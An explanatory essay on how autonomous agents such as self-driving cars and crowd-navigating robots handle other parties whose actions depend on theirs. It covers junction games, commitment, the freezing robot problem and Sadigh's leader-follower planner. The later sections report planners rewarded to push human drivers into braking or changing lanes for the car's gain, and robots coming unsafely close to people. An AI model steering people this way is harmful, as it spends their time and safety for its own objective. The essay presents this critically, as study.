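# How AI agents should act when other parties' intentions are unclear and depend on what the agent does

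## When another party's behaviour depends on yours

Two cars, one driven by a person and the other by software, reach a junction at the same moment, with no lights or signs to settle who goes first. Each driver would like to go first but would much rather wait than crash, and neither knows what the other will do. The software can't settle the matter by prediction alone, because what the person does depends on what the software does. The person will probably go if the software brakes and wait if it keeps rolling.

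Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose value depends on what somebody else chooses. Mathematicians and economists worked out most of its core between the 1940s and the 1960s, mainly with firms, governments and card players in mind. AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal, now face the same problems when they drive among people or bargain with them. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys the use of game theory for self-driving cars on motorways, slip roads, roundabouts, junctions without signals and race tracks. These settings all involve interactive uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what another party will do when that depends partly on what the agent does.

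### Three kinds of uncertainty

A delivery robot's actions don't affect whether it rains, so the robot can forecast the weather first and then decide whether to carry a cover, weighing the extra load against the damage rain could do to the parcel.

Another kind of unknown is a hidden, stable fact about a person, such as their patience or the highest price they will pay. Game theorists call such a fact the person's type. The agent's actions do not change the type, but they can reveal it, and the person may have good reason to hide it.

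An agent's own actions can help cause another party's response. At the junction, for example, whether the other driver will go may not be settled until the software acts. The agent therefore needs to forecast the response to each action open to it and compare those forecasts when choosing what to do.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a player's type from its response. A player puts probabilities on the unknown independent variables, those "not depending on the players' own strategy choices", such as a rival firm's costs. The price the rival will charge is a strategy choice, so the player has to work it out from the game itself.

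Even an agent that knew the other party's type perfectly might not know how to respond. Thomas Schelling, another economist, made this argument with a house sale in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this, but the buyer says he will not pay more than $16,000. Whether the seller should give in depends on whether the buyer will hold out, which depends on whether the buyer expects the seller to give in. Both prefer any price between their limits to no sale, so each could retreat from almost any position, and each knows that the other could. Schelling also describes two dynamite trucks that meet on a road wide enough for one. Someone who knew both trucks' loads and timetables still could not tell which one would back up.

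An agent may be unsure both of another party's type and of how that party will respond to its actions. A pedestrian at the kerb may want to cross or may be waiting for a friend, and she may be bold or timid, but whether she steps out also depends on whether the car slows. A negotiator has a private limit, and concedes more or less readily depending on how firm the agent seems. These two unknowns are hard to tell apart from behaviour. A pedestrian who stays put may be timid, or she may have stayed because the car kept coming. A buyer who refuses an offer may have reached her limit or may be waiting for a better one.

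In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh says the self-driving industry commonly assumes that people act as external disturbances, like moving obstacles. This simplification is reasonable for a car three lanes away. It works much less well when the agent and another driver want the same gap, because the agent's own movement is one of the main causes of what happens next. It can also cause freezing, in which an agent stops because its planner rates every way forward as unsafe.

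### Beliefs, best responses and equilibria

An agent's belief is its set of probabilities over the other party's possible types or goals. Bayes' rule is the standard way to update it:

P(type | behaviour) = P(behaviour | type) × P(type) / P(behaviour)

Lin and Tian list creeping and hesitation among the implicit signals at junctions without lights. Suppose, using invented figures, that one driver in five is impatient, and that impatient drivers creep forward at a junction 60% of the time and patient ones 10% of the time. If the agent sees the other car creep, the probability that its driver is impatient rises from 20% to 60% (0.12/0.20). If the car stays still, the probability falls to 10%.

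Now suppose the agent comes to a full stop before the other car does anything. Drivers of both types may take that as an invitation, so suppose that impatient ones creep forward 90% of the time and patient ones 45%. The same creep now raises the probability of impatience only to 0.18/0.54, or one in three. An agent that ignored its own stop would still arrive at 60%, and over many junctions would overestimate how common impatient drivers are. Bayes' rule still works under interactive uncertainty, but the likelihoods have to account for what the agent itself just did.

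A party's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others do. For example, a car's best response is to wait if the other car is certain to go, and to go if the other car is certain to wait. When the agent is unsure what the other party will do, it compares how well each action would turn out on average, given how likely it thinks each possibility is.

An equilibrium, usually called a Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which each party's strategy is a best response to the others'. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by keeping left when everyone else keeps right. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, and the definition does not favour either one. Nash proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. A strategy that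 randomises among moves is called a mixed strategy. In equilibrium, the moves in the mix all do equally well against the other players' strategies, because a player would drop any move that did worse than another. The calculation for the junction uses this condition.

Equilibrium is harder to define when players' types are hidden. A seller needs an opinion about the buyer's limit, then about the buyer's opinion of the seller's limit, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before the game that assigns each player a type. Players see only their own type, but they all know the lottery's odds and can reason from them. Shared odds are a strong assumption, plausible for two firms that have competed for years but much less so for a driverless car and a pedestrian who has never encountered one. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose probabilities could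 not all come from the same odds.

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one party acts first and the other responds to what it sees. A lorry that has already pulled halfway out of a side road is the leader, and the approaching car, which can only brake, is the follower. For each move it could make, the leader works out the follower's best response, then picks the move whose result it prefers. Much of the planning software for self-driving cars builds on this reasoning.

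Commitment means binding oneself to a course of action in a way the other party can see and believes. The idea owes most to Schelling, who recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that it came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding textbook of game theory, which he had not read. His example is again the sale of a house, which is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so his refusal to pay it is no longer a bluff, and the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

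The bet has to be visible to the seller and irreversible. Schelling pointed out that the seller might track down the third party and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released. He also noted that if buyer and seller each post a binding letter and the letters cross, they are stuck with incompatible positions and there is no sale. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) described commitment as visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs. For example, a driver on a collision course might remove the steering wheel. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, describes the effect as turning a one-stage game into a two-stage game, with the driver who removed the wheel as the leader.

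### The junction game in seconds

Suppose each driver at the junction must choose to go or wait without seeing the other's choice. The figures below are delays in seconds, with a collision counted as an equivalent delay.

| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes** | 1,000 each | agent 0, other 5 |
| **Agent waits** | agent 5, other 0 | 8 each |

The numbers are illustrative, especially the one for a collision. The order of the outcomes matches a crossroads game in Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*. In that game, if both drivers slow down, they still have to settle who goes first, which is worse for both than if only one had slowed. That is why the delay here is 8 seconds when both wait and 5 seconds for giving way.

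This structure has more than one name in game theory. It is a game of Chicken in the broad sense that each party prefers the other to yield and both lose most if neither does. In strict Chicken, however, a driver who swerves is better off if the other swerves too, whereas a driver who waits at the junction is better off if the other goes. In *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, Rapoport (1967) sorted the symmetric two-player, two-move games and found only four with a real conflict of interest. In one of them, the "leader" game, a player who alone departs from the cautious outcome benefits both players, and benefits most. The junction fits this description because when only one car goes, it loses no time instead of 8 seconds, and the other car loses 5 seconds instead of 8.

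If neither driver randomises, the game has two equilibria: the agent goes and the other driver waits, or the other driver goes and the agent waits. In the first, the agent loses nothing, so it cannot do better. The other driver loses 5 seconds but would lose 1,000 by going too. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, and when two identical cars arrive together, any argument for giving one priority also applies to the other.

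Nash also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects its symmetries, so there must be one in which both drivers follow the same plan. Let q be the probability that the other car goes. Then:

- Going costs the agent 1,000q on average.
- Waiting costs 5q + 8(1 − q), which is 8 − 3q.

A driver will mix going and waiting only if both have the same expected loss. If the other driver goes with probability q, the expected loss is 1,000q from going and 8 − 3q from waiting. Setting these equal gives q = 8/1003, or about 0.8%, so each driver goes on roughly one occasion in 125 and waits otherwise.

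In this arrangement, both cars wait in about 98% of meetings, exactly one goes in about 1.6%, and they collide about once in 15,700. Each driver expects to lose about 7.98 seconds per meeting, nearly all of it from mutual waiting. A driver who always gives way to one who takes priority loses 5 seconds, so two careful drivers with equal claims each do worse than that.

Drivers wait even more often when the penalty for a collision is more realistic. At 10,000 seconds, each driver goes about 0.08% of the time, and both wait in 99.8% of meetings. As the penalty grows, the expected loss approaches 8 seconds but never exceeds it.

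Drivers don't have to choose at random to produce this equilibrium. If they differ slightly in how much of a hurry they are in, and each goes only when unusually rushed, then to the other driver this looks like a small random chance of going. Larger differences between drivers can change the outcome. Suppose that one driver in a hundred always goes, and that nobody can tell these drivers from the rest. An ordinary driver then faces at least a 1% chance that the other car will go, which is above the 0.8% at which going stops being worthwhile, so the best response is always to wait. When two ordinary drivers meet, both will wait, even though neither intends to push through, because each has to allow for the chance that the other is a driver who always goes.

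One driver could break the tie by committing to go. To make going the better choice whatever the other car does, he would need to face a penalty of more than 995 seconds for waiting. With a smaller penalty, he would still do better to yield to a car that was clearly coming. If both drivers took on the larger penalty, they would crash.

### What a shared convention is worth

Real junctions work better than the symmetric equilibrium, probably because some cue usually distinguishes the drivers. One arrived slightly earlier, is on the other's right, or is on the bigger road. These cues can help without changing any number in the table, because both drivers can see them and know which role each cue assigns.

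Once both drivers know the rule, neither has a reason to break it. As Grueneisen (2019) points out about yield signs, yielding is in a driver's own interest if everyone else thinks it is that driver's turn to yield. In the junction game, the driver with priority loses 0 seconds and the driver who yields loses 5, while without a rule each loses nearly 8. The driver who yields therefore saves about 3 seconds per meeting, even if the rule is unfair and makes the same driver yield every time. If each driver has priority half the time, as would roughly happen under a rule of giving way to the right, each loses an average of 2.5 seconds per meeting.

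Schelling described a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. The bystander has no authority, and the directions may favour some cars over others, but they can clear the jam well enough to benefit "even the cars most discriminated against". He also thought the white line down the middle of a road could be well off-centre before the drivers with less room found it worth ignoring. In the junction game, the party that yields under a rule is better off than with no rule as long as yielding delays it by less than the 8 seconds lost when both parties wait.

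A convention requires both parties to know it. By the table's figures, the driver with priority should go only if the chance that the other driver will yield is above 99.2%. If only 95% of drivers respected the rule, a driver who relied on it alone and went would lose 50 seconds on average, compared with a little under 8 for waiting. The game exaggerates the danger because it treats "go" as final, whereas a real car can edge out and stop again. Even so, 95% compliance is not enough for a driver who cannot see what the other car is doing, so the driver with priority still has reason to watch whether the other car is slowing down.

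## Why cautious agents freeze or deadlock

A robot crossing a busy room can forecast where each person will walk over the next few seconds, then look for a path that keeps clear of every forecast. The roboticist Pete Trautman calls this design "predict-then-act" in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), and says that nearly every study of robots moving among people used it before 2010. Such a robot usually repeats both steps several times a second, following only the first part of each path before it looks again and replans.

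Suppose software with the same design plays the junction game. It forecasts from past traffic a 20% chance that the other car will go, and treats that figure as fixed. The expected loss is 200 seconds for going (0.2 × 1,000) and 7.4 seconds for waiting (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 8), so the software waits. If the other car waits too, the software repeats the calculation a moment later and gets the same answer.

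### How forecasts fill a room

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, explained why this design fails in crowds. Roboticists now call the failure the freezing robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, set out the argument at length:

1. The robot forecasts each person's path without taking its own path into account.
2. It gives each path it could take a cost, made up of the path's length and a penalty for likely collisions, and picks the cheapest.
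3. The floor has a fixed area, so every extra person's forecast covers more of what was free.
4. In a dense enough crowd the forecasts cover all the free space, and even the cheapest path looks unsafe.

The robot then stops or takes a long, sometimes dangerous detour. Trautman treats both as symptoms of the same problem, because a usable path typically exists.

Forecasts also become less precise the further ahead they reach. If a person walks at 1.3 metres a second and the robot knows her direction only to within 20 degrees either way, in three seconds she could be anywhere across a band more than two and a half metres wide. The bands for a handful of people will cover a small room.

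### Why perfect forecasts do not help

Many researchers blamed the freezing on how uncertain the forecasts were. Some built more detailed models of how people walk. Others held the uncertainty at a small constant value, reasoning that the robot would soon look again and correct any error. These methods work when the crowd is sparse.

Trautman responded by supposing that the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk. Their paths are then fixed, and the robot has to find a route through the remaining space. As more people arrive, that space shrinks and the best route gets worse. Uncertainty about people's paths can only make this worse, because the robot then has to avoid a larger area around each person. The argument shows that the robot will get stuck at some crowd density, but not what that density is.

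Suppose a robot half a metre wide meets four people walking abreast in a corridor three metres wide. If each person is also half a metre wide and they are evenly spaced between the walls, every gap is 20 centimetres. The robot cannot pass, however precisely it knows where they will walk. But if the inner two each move outwards by 20 centimetres and the outer two by 10, a 60-centimetre gap opens in the middle. People often make room for one another like this. In video of pedestrians that Trautman used, a group walking shoulder to shoulder parted when somebody came the other way.

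A forecast that ignores the robot can be perfect only if the robot doesn't affect where people walk. Similarly, at the junction, the 20% chance that the other car goes may be right if the agent sits still. But if the agent visibly starting to go cuts that chance to 0.1%, the expected loss from going is 1 second, compared with 7.4 seconds from waiting, so the agent should go.

The effect has to be large, though. Going beats waiting only if it brings the other car's chance of going below 0.74%. A driver who cuts that chance from 20% to 1% would still lose 10 seconds on average by going.

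### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause included the robot's influence in the forecast by treating the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasting all the paths together. They called this method interacting Gaussian processes. Trautman rejected the alternative of assuming that everybody will get out of the robot's way, because it treats the crowd as something the robot can fully control, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

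A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Here each curve is a path that somebody might take across the floor. The method starts with a separate distribution for each party, fitted to recorded movements and centred on a fairly direct route to that party's goal. It then multiplies them together with a term, ψ, that penalises paths for coming too close:

P(all paths | observations) = (1/Z) × ψ(all paths) × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × P(person 2's path) × …

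Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For every pair of parties and every moment, ψ contains the factor

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the penalty. Trautman set h to the closest that two pedestrians came to each other, and α between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two parties are in the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are three times h apart. The factors multiply over time, so a pair that stays h apart for five steps has its probability cut to about 1%.

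Multiplying the probabilities of the parties' paths makes the forecast cooperative. Under a Gaussian distribution, the logarithm of a path's probability falls with the square of its deviation from the expected route. Suppose two equally flexible parties need an extra metre between them. The total penalty is 1² = 1 if one party swerves the whole metre, but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if each swerves half a metre. Sharing the swerve is therefore more probable, so the forecast shows both parties moving aside.

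To steer, the robot finds the most probable combination of paths and takes the first step along its own path in that combination. Then it looks again and repeats. The software can't compute this combination exactly, so it draws random paths for every party from their separate distributions and weights each set of paths by ψ. In the real-world trials, the robot could replan about ten times a second because it considered only the five people it was most likely to hit.

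The robot finds the most likely way for everyone to get past one another and carries out its own part, which works if the others carry out theirs. This differs from working out a best response, which would require predicting how each person would react to each of its possible moves.

### The cafeteria experiment

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested the method in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres a second had to cross six metres of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the customers. Signs at the doors warned them about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. Customers had hardly noticed an early version of the robot, so the team made it more noticeable with extra camera arms, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

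The team collected 488 runs over about three months, using four planners and, for comparison, people driving the robot by remote control:

- The noncooperative planner forecast each person's most likely path and steered around it.
- The basic interacting planner used the method above, with a single known goal for each person.
- The multi-goal interacting planner also allowed for several places that a customer might be heading, such as the pizza counter.
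- The reactive planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed that kept the risk of collision in the next half-second below a threshold.

An operator walked within a few metres of the robot. He stopped it if it came within a metre of somebody and neither of them was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The team counted these runs as unsafe, so the rates below are for collisions that seemed imminent, not actual ones.

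| Driver | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 63% |
| Basic interacting planner | 89 | 28% |
| Multi-goal interacting planner | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | None, by design |
| Person with remote control | 85 | None, by definition |

The noncooperative planner used the same multi-goal forecasts as the best interacting planner, while the basic interacting planner used cruder ones. Even so, the basic interacting planner was unsafe less than half as often as the noncooperative planner. This is the most direct evidence for Trautman and Krause's claim that modeling cooperation matters more than forecasting individuals better.

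Only the reactive planner froze. It slowed sharply as the room filled, and above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward until the crowd thinned. The team did not report what percentage of runs halted. Some of the halting happened because the planner could change speed but could not steer around people.

The noncooperative planner could steer and tended to creep along the walls, where the robot's movements were not precise enough to avoid a collision. It finished only 40 of its 126 runs. Those 40 runs were reasonably quick, mostly because the crowd happened to leave an opening. The multi-goal interacting planner took about as long as the human drivers at most densities.

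The threefold difference between 63% and 19% probably overstates the multi-goal planner's advantage, because the two planners did not face equally dense crowds. About 69% of the multi-goal planner's runs fell in the three sparsest density bands, compared with 41% of the noncooperative planner's. If the multi-goal planner had kept its unsafe rate in each band but faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs, which is half the noncooperative rate instead of a third. This estimate is also rough, because some bands hold fewer than ten runs.

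Trautman, who designed the interacting planners, was also the operator in every run and decided which runs counted as unsafe. The team acknowledged that having him so close probably affected how the crowd behaved, and tried to keep conditions the same for each planner. None of this seems likely to explain the whole gap. But the interacting planners didn't work at every density either. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when customers stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the planners that attempted the crossing consistently failed, and people found the robot extremely hard to drive.

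### When people do not make room

A planner that assumes others will cooperate can drive at someone who hasn't seen it or doesn't intend to move. In the junction game, suppose that most drivers respond when the agent starts to go, so that their chance of going falls to 0.1%, but that some don't notice and still go 20% of the time. By going, the agent loses an average of 1 second against the first group and 200 seconds against the second. Going is then better than waiting only if fewer than about 3% of drivers are in the second group.

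Trautman replies that the robot starts out expecting cooperation but can revise that expectation. As it approaches someone who keeps walking straight ahead, it gathers evidence that the person will not yield, and it changes its plan to go around them. Trautman reports seeing this in the cafeteria. This argument works well for a robot that can stop from full speed in half a second, within a few centimetres. It is weaker for a car at 50 kilometres an hour, which needs roughly 14 metres to stop once the brakes are on, and so has to decide much earlier whether the other party will cooperate.

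*Frozone* (2020) describes a method for moderately dense crowds, of up to one person per square metre, that doesn't rely on pedestrians to cooperate. The robot tracks nearby pedestrians, identifies which of them could box it in, and steers away from the area where this could happen before it gets there. This seems sensible where there is another route. According to the paper, beyond a certain density it is hard to avoid freezing completely without people's help.

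The penalty term has also been criticized. According to *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017), a formula that depends only on distance can capture simple encounters but does not carry over to complex crowds. Trautman and Patel argued in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (2020) that fixed settings such as h build in an unwarranted assumption about how far people will give way. In their revised method, the strength of the interaction depends only on the forecasts, and a wider forecast counts as greater flexibility. This measure is questionable because a person can be unpredictable without being willing to give way. Trautman and Patel call their own model of flexibility impoverished.

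They also warned that simulations can make cooperative planners look safer than they are. One version of the interacting method had no collisions in a simulator, where the simulated people gave way very readily. Against a recording of a real crowd, it was unsafe in 17% of runs, meaning it came closer to somebody than any two people in the recording came to each other. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, also had no collisions in its developers' simulations but was unsafe in 17% of runs against the recording.

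Learning from experience is a popular remedy for freezing, as in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), but it does not always work. Trautman and Patel retrained the learned planner in a crowded simulated corridor, and in 71% of runs it took paths more than 25% longer than a human's, which they classed as freezing behaviour. When they trained it in a sparser corridor, it became unsafe in 21% of runs.

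Trautman and Patel's revised method was unsafe in 5% of 181 runs against the recorded crowd. For each run, they removed one pedestrian from the recording and gave the planner that person's start and finish. The rest of the crowd had already made room for the missing person, so at least one path existed. But recorded people cannot react to a robot that takes a different path, or hold their ground against one that pushes in. They said they had not yet tested the method in the real world.

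### Freezing, deadlock and sidestepping

Freezing is one agent's failure to act, and it doesn't require anyone else to be waiting for that agent. The reactive robot in the cafeteria stood still while customers went on collecting their lunch. It moved again when the crowd thinned, and it could have moved sooner with a better model of what people would do.

A deadlock takes at least two parties, each waiting for the other to move. In the junction game, it lasts only because neither driver knows that the other will wait. Two cars using the fixed 20% forecast will deadlock every time they meet, because each stays frozen while the other does. Drivers with much better models can also deadlock for a while if each is polite or thinks the other has priority. To end the deadlock, one driver has to go first and the other has to notice and keep waiting.

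One frozen agent can also draw people into a deadlock. Trautman and colleagues noted that a completely stopped robot is hard to read, because a person can't tell whether it is switched off or waiting for her to pass. If she waits to find out, neither moves. Their interacting robot avoided stopping completely by turning on the spot while it looked for a way through. This did not always clear the way. One customer noticed what it was doing and stayed in front of it as it turned.

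Two people who meet in a corridor may both step to the same side, then both step back. Both keep moving, but neither gets past. This is a pure coordination problem rather than a dispute over who goes first, because each would be happy to pass on either side as long as their choices fit together. A rule such as keeping to the right solves it without making either worse off. Without a rule, they can each toss a coin to pick a side, which works half the time and so takes two attempts on average. Two robots running the same fixed program can do worse, because they may keep making the same correction at the same time.

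A method called reciprocal velocity obstacles guarantees that robots will avoid this back-and-forth if they all follow it. It assumes that every party chooses its speed and direction by a set procedure. Trautman tried it in the cafeteria and found it unsafe even with a single pedestrian, partly because the tracking data were noisy and partly because people don't follow the procedure.

### Robotaxi standstills

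Videos of stalled driverless taxis are common, but they rarely show what the software was waiting for. In November 2026, 23 Waymo robotaxis lined up behind a van in San Francisco. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, attributed this to a double solid line that kept them from overtaking, which makes it a problem with a road rule. The same month, a Tesla Cybercab got stuck between two Waymos in Austin, Texas. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported that the standoff began when one of the Waymos turned into the wrong lane, so mutual waiting did not start it.

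A better candidate for deadlock is an encounter in Austin in October 2026. A Waymo and a car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, met head-on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, and a Cybercab also got caught in the jam. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) reported the encounter in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept inching forward and would not give way. The Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, but went back and forth repeatedly without clearing the jam. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, says that standoffs between two robotaxis had already happened.

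The Austin cars were clearly in one another's way, and the Phoenix report attributes the problem to the lack of any means for different companies' cars to agree on who goes first. But at least two of the cars kept moving, so this wasn't purely a case of cars waiting for each other. The Waymo seems not to have given way, while the Cybercab tried to yield and failed. This interpretation is based on the video and the account of the person filming, without the companies' records of what each car was trying to do.

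## Planning through the other party's response

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner for self-driving cars that predicts how a nearby driver would respond to each manoeuvre it considers, then picks the manoeuvre with the best outcome given that response. Trautman and Krause's robot doesn't work out how people would react to each of its possible moves.

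### One optimisation inside another

The planner looks N time steps ahead. Let u_R be the robot car's steering and acceleration over those steps, u_H the driver's, and x₀ the current positions and speeds. Each party has a reward, R_R or R_H, which measures how well those steps go for that party. The driver's predicted response to a robot plan is

u_H*(x₀, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

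and the robot's plan is

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

The software has to solve the driver's optimization problem before it can score even one candidate plan. A predict-then-act planner fixes the driver's actions, u_H, in advance and solves only the robot's problem.

This is a leader-follower game with the robot as leader. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, started from a more general game in which the robot car and the human driver each try to influence the other and neither knows the other's reward. Sadigh simplified it because the full game takes too much computation, it is unclear which equilibrium to choose, and people don't solve games in everyday tasks.

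### Learning what the driver wants

The planner needs to know R_H, and Sadigh estimated it from recorded driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. The driver's reward at each step is a weighted sum of features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. The weights, w, are unknown. The method assumes that drivers choose better-scoring drives more often, but not always:

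P(u_H | x₀, w) = exp(R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x₀, u_R, ũ_H)) dũ_H

The integral covers every drive the person could have made. A drive that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The software adjusts the weights to make the recorded drives as probable as possible.

The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed routes computed in advance. Those cars could not react to the driver, so the recordings contain no real negotiation over who goes first.

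### Differentiating through the response

The software improves the robot's plan by small adjustments, so it needs to know how each adjustment would change the robot's reward. Part of the change is direct, and part comes through the driver:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The difficult term is ∂u_H*/∂u_R, the change in the driver's best response, because no formula gives u_H* directly. Sadigh used implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, no small change would improve the driver's reward, so ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. This must still hold after the robot adjusts its plan, and differentiating it gives

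∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Suppose the robot moves a distance r towards a driver's lane and she slows by an amount h, both in arbitrary units. Her reward is −h² − 3(r − h)², so she dislikes both slowing and having the robot closer than she has made room for. The second derivative with respect to h is −8 and the mixed derivative is 6, so the formula gives 6/8, meaning she slows by 0.75 for each unit the robot moves over.

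Now let the robot's reward be 2r − r² − 2(r − h)². If the robot assumes she won't slow at all, its best choice is to move over by 0.33. If it accounts for her response, it should move over by 0.89, nearly three times as far.

The calculation improves the plan in small steps, using small changes in the driver's response. At a junction, though, the response can jump from going first to waiting, so the calculation can settle on a plan on one side of the jump and miss a better one on the other.

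### Replanning at every step

Like the crowd robots, the car carries out only the first step of each plan before replanning, an approach called model predictive control. This keeps the computation short and limits the damage when the driver does something unexpected. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) points out that a plan made once at the start does not account for errors in the model of the human.

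*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes an online study of replanning in which 234 people worked with an animated robot on puzzles about the shortest route through a set of points. Some robots kept to their original plan, and others recomputed it whenever the person reached a new point. Both kinds planned as if the person would follow the best joint plan, which people often did not. Teams with replanning robots finished significantly faster. A wrong prediction in this task only delayed the team, but on the road, replanning after a wrong prediction helps only if the car can still change course.

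### Merging ahead and backing up

In a poster by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, a planner that treats another driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while one that accounts for her response merges in front because it predicts that she will brake. In other tests, the response-based planner's car straddled two lanes so that the driver behind moved into a third, and reversed slightly at a four-way stop so that the other driver went first.

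The optimisation found these manoeuvres, and nobody programmed them as signals. In the main experiments, though, Sadigh did program the effect on the driver. To get the robot to slow the driver down, for example, Sadigh included a penalty on the square of the driver's speed in the robot's reward. Merging ahead also emerged when the robot's only aim was to reach its own goal faster.

Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then drove three scenarios in a simple simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view of the road from above. In the control condition, the robot's reward covered only its own speed and safety. In the experimental condition, the reward also included the intended effect on the person.

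- On the motorway, people drove more slowly when the robot's reward favoured this (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001).
- When the robot blocked two lanes, people moved further left or right, whichever its reward favoured (F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001).
- At the junction, more people went first when the robot's reward favoured this (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

People moved in the intended direction but followed it less closely than simulated drivers who matched the model. The effects are too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. However, ten people are too few to show how often a driver would refuse to brake, and a simulator removes most of the reason to be afraid.

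The experiment also doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting responses. Dragan describes the comparison robot as one that treated people as obstacles, but in Sadigh's account the two conditions differ in what the robot was rewarded for. The study therefore shows that the planner can influence people in a chosen direction. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) does report that this planner is more efficient than one that treats people as obstacles. But that refers to the robot's efficiency, and the robot's reward doesn't account for the human driver's lost time unless a designer adds a courtesy term.

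### Where the model of the driver can fail

The planner assumes that the driver knows what the robot is about to do. Sadigh reasoned that over a short horizon a driver can extrapolate the robot's movements well enough. But if the car plans to hold its lane for one second and then cut across, the planner predicts that the driver will start braking immediately. A real driver would see a car holding its lane and start braking a second later. If she brakes at 3 metres per second squared, then three seconds into the manoeuvre she is 7.5 metres further forward than the plan predicted, which could be the whole gap. At a junction, the same mistake can leave both cars waiting. The robot car plans to stay stopped and predicts that the driver will go, but she waits because she can't see that it will stay stopped.

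Drivers may also fail to give the best response. A driver looking at a phone won't brake for a merging car. A hesitant driver may leave a gap unused while the robot waits for her to take it. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), the follower model is the main difficulty in this kind of planning, because it has to capture intentions and reaction delays as well as movement.

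In the lane example, the bold plan earns the robot 0.89 if the driver responds and −0.59 if she doesn't. The cautious plan earns 0.54 and 0.33 in the same two cases. The bold plan is better only if she is more than about 73% likely to respond. With a realistic penalty for a collision, that threshold would be much higher.

The car's model of the driver's reward may be wrong even if she is attentive and consistent. Sadigh acknowledged that some drivers are more aggressive than the learned model and would not brake for a merge, while others are more defensive. The car may cut in too close if it overestimates her willingness to brake, and if it underestimates her willingness, it may sit in its lane waiting for a gap she would have made. Sadigh later had the car estimate the driver's reward as it drove, partly by choosing actions that would reveal more about it. In Sadigh's later account, the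 car drops the merge if the driver seems distracted. In some experiments with this version, the car still came dangerously close to the other vehicle or collided with it. Sadigh attributed these failures to the car's own reward, which did not balance safety against progress well enough.

Finally, the driver has to accept being the follower, because the model assumes that drivers take the robot's plan as given and never try to change it. A real driver might speed up to make the robot back off. They may crash if both try to lead, and if both back off at once, they are waiting again. Sadigh says the model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios" but expected it to be good enough for everyday driving. That seems reasonable for a single encounter with a stranger, but less so for drivers who meet the same software every day, because they can learn that it yields when challenged.

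### Planners without a leader

Another approach is to treat the encounter as a game in which neither party leads, and search for an equilibrium. The search is difficult because the parties can steer and accelerate in endlessly many ways. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, developed a fast approximate method:

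1. Guess a strategy for every party and simulate the movements that result.
2. Close to those movements, approximate the physics with linear equations and each party's costs with quadratic ones.
3. Solve this simpler game, for which mathematicians already have an efficient exact method.
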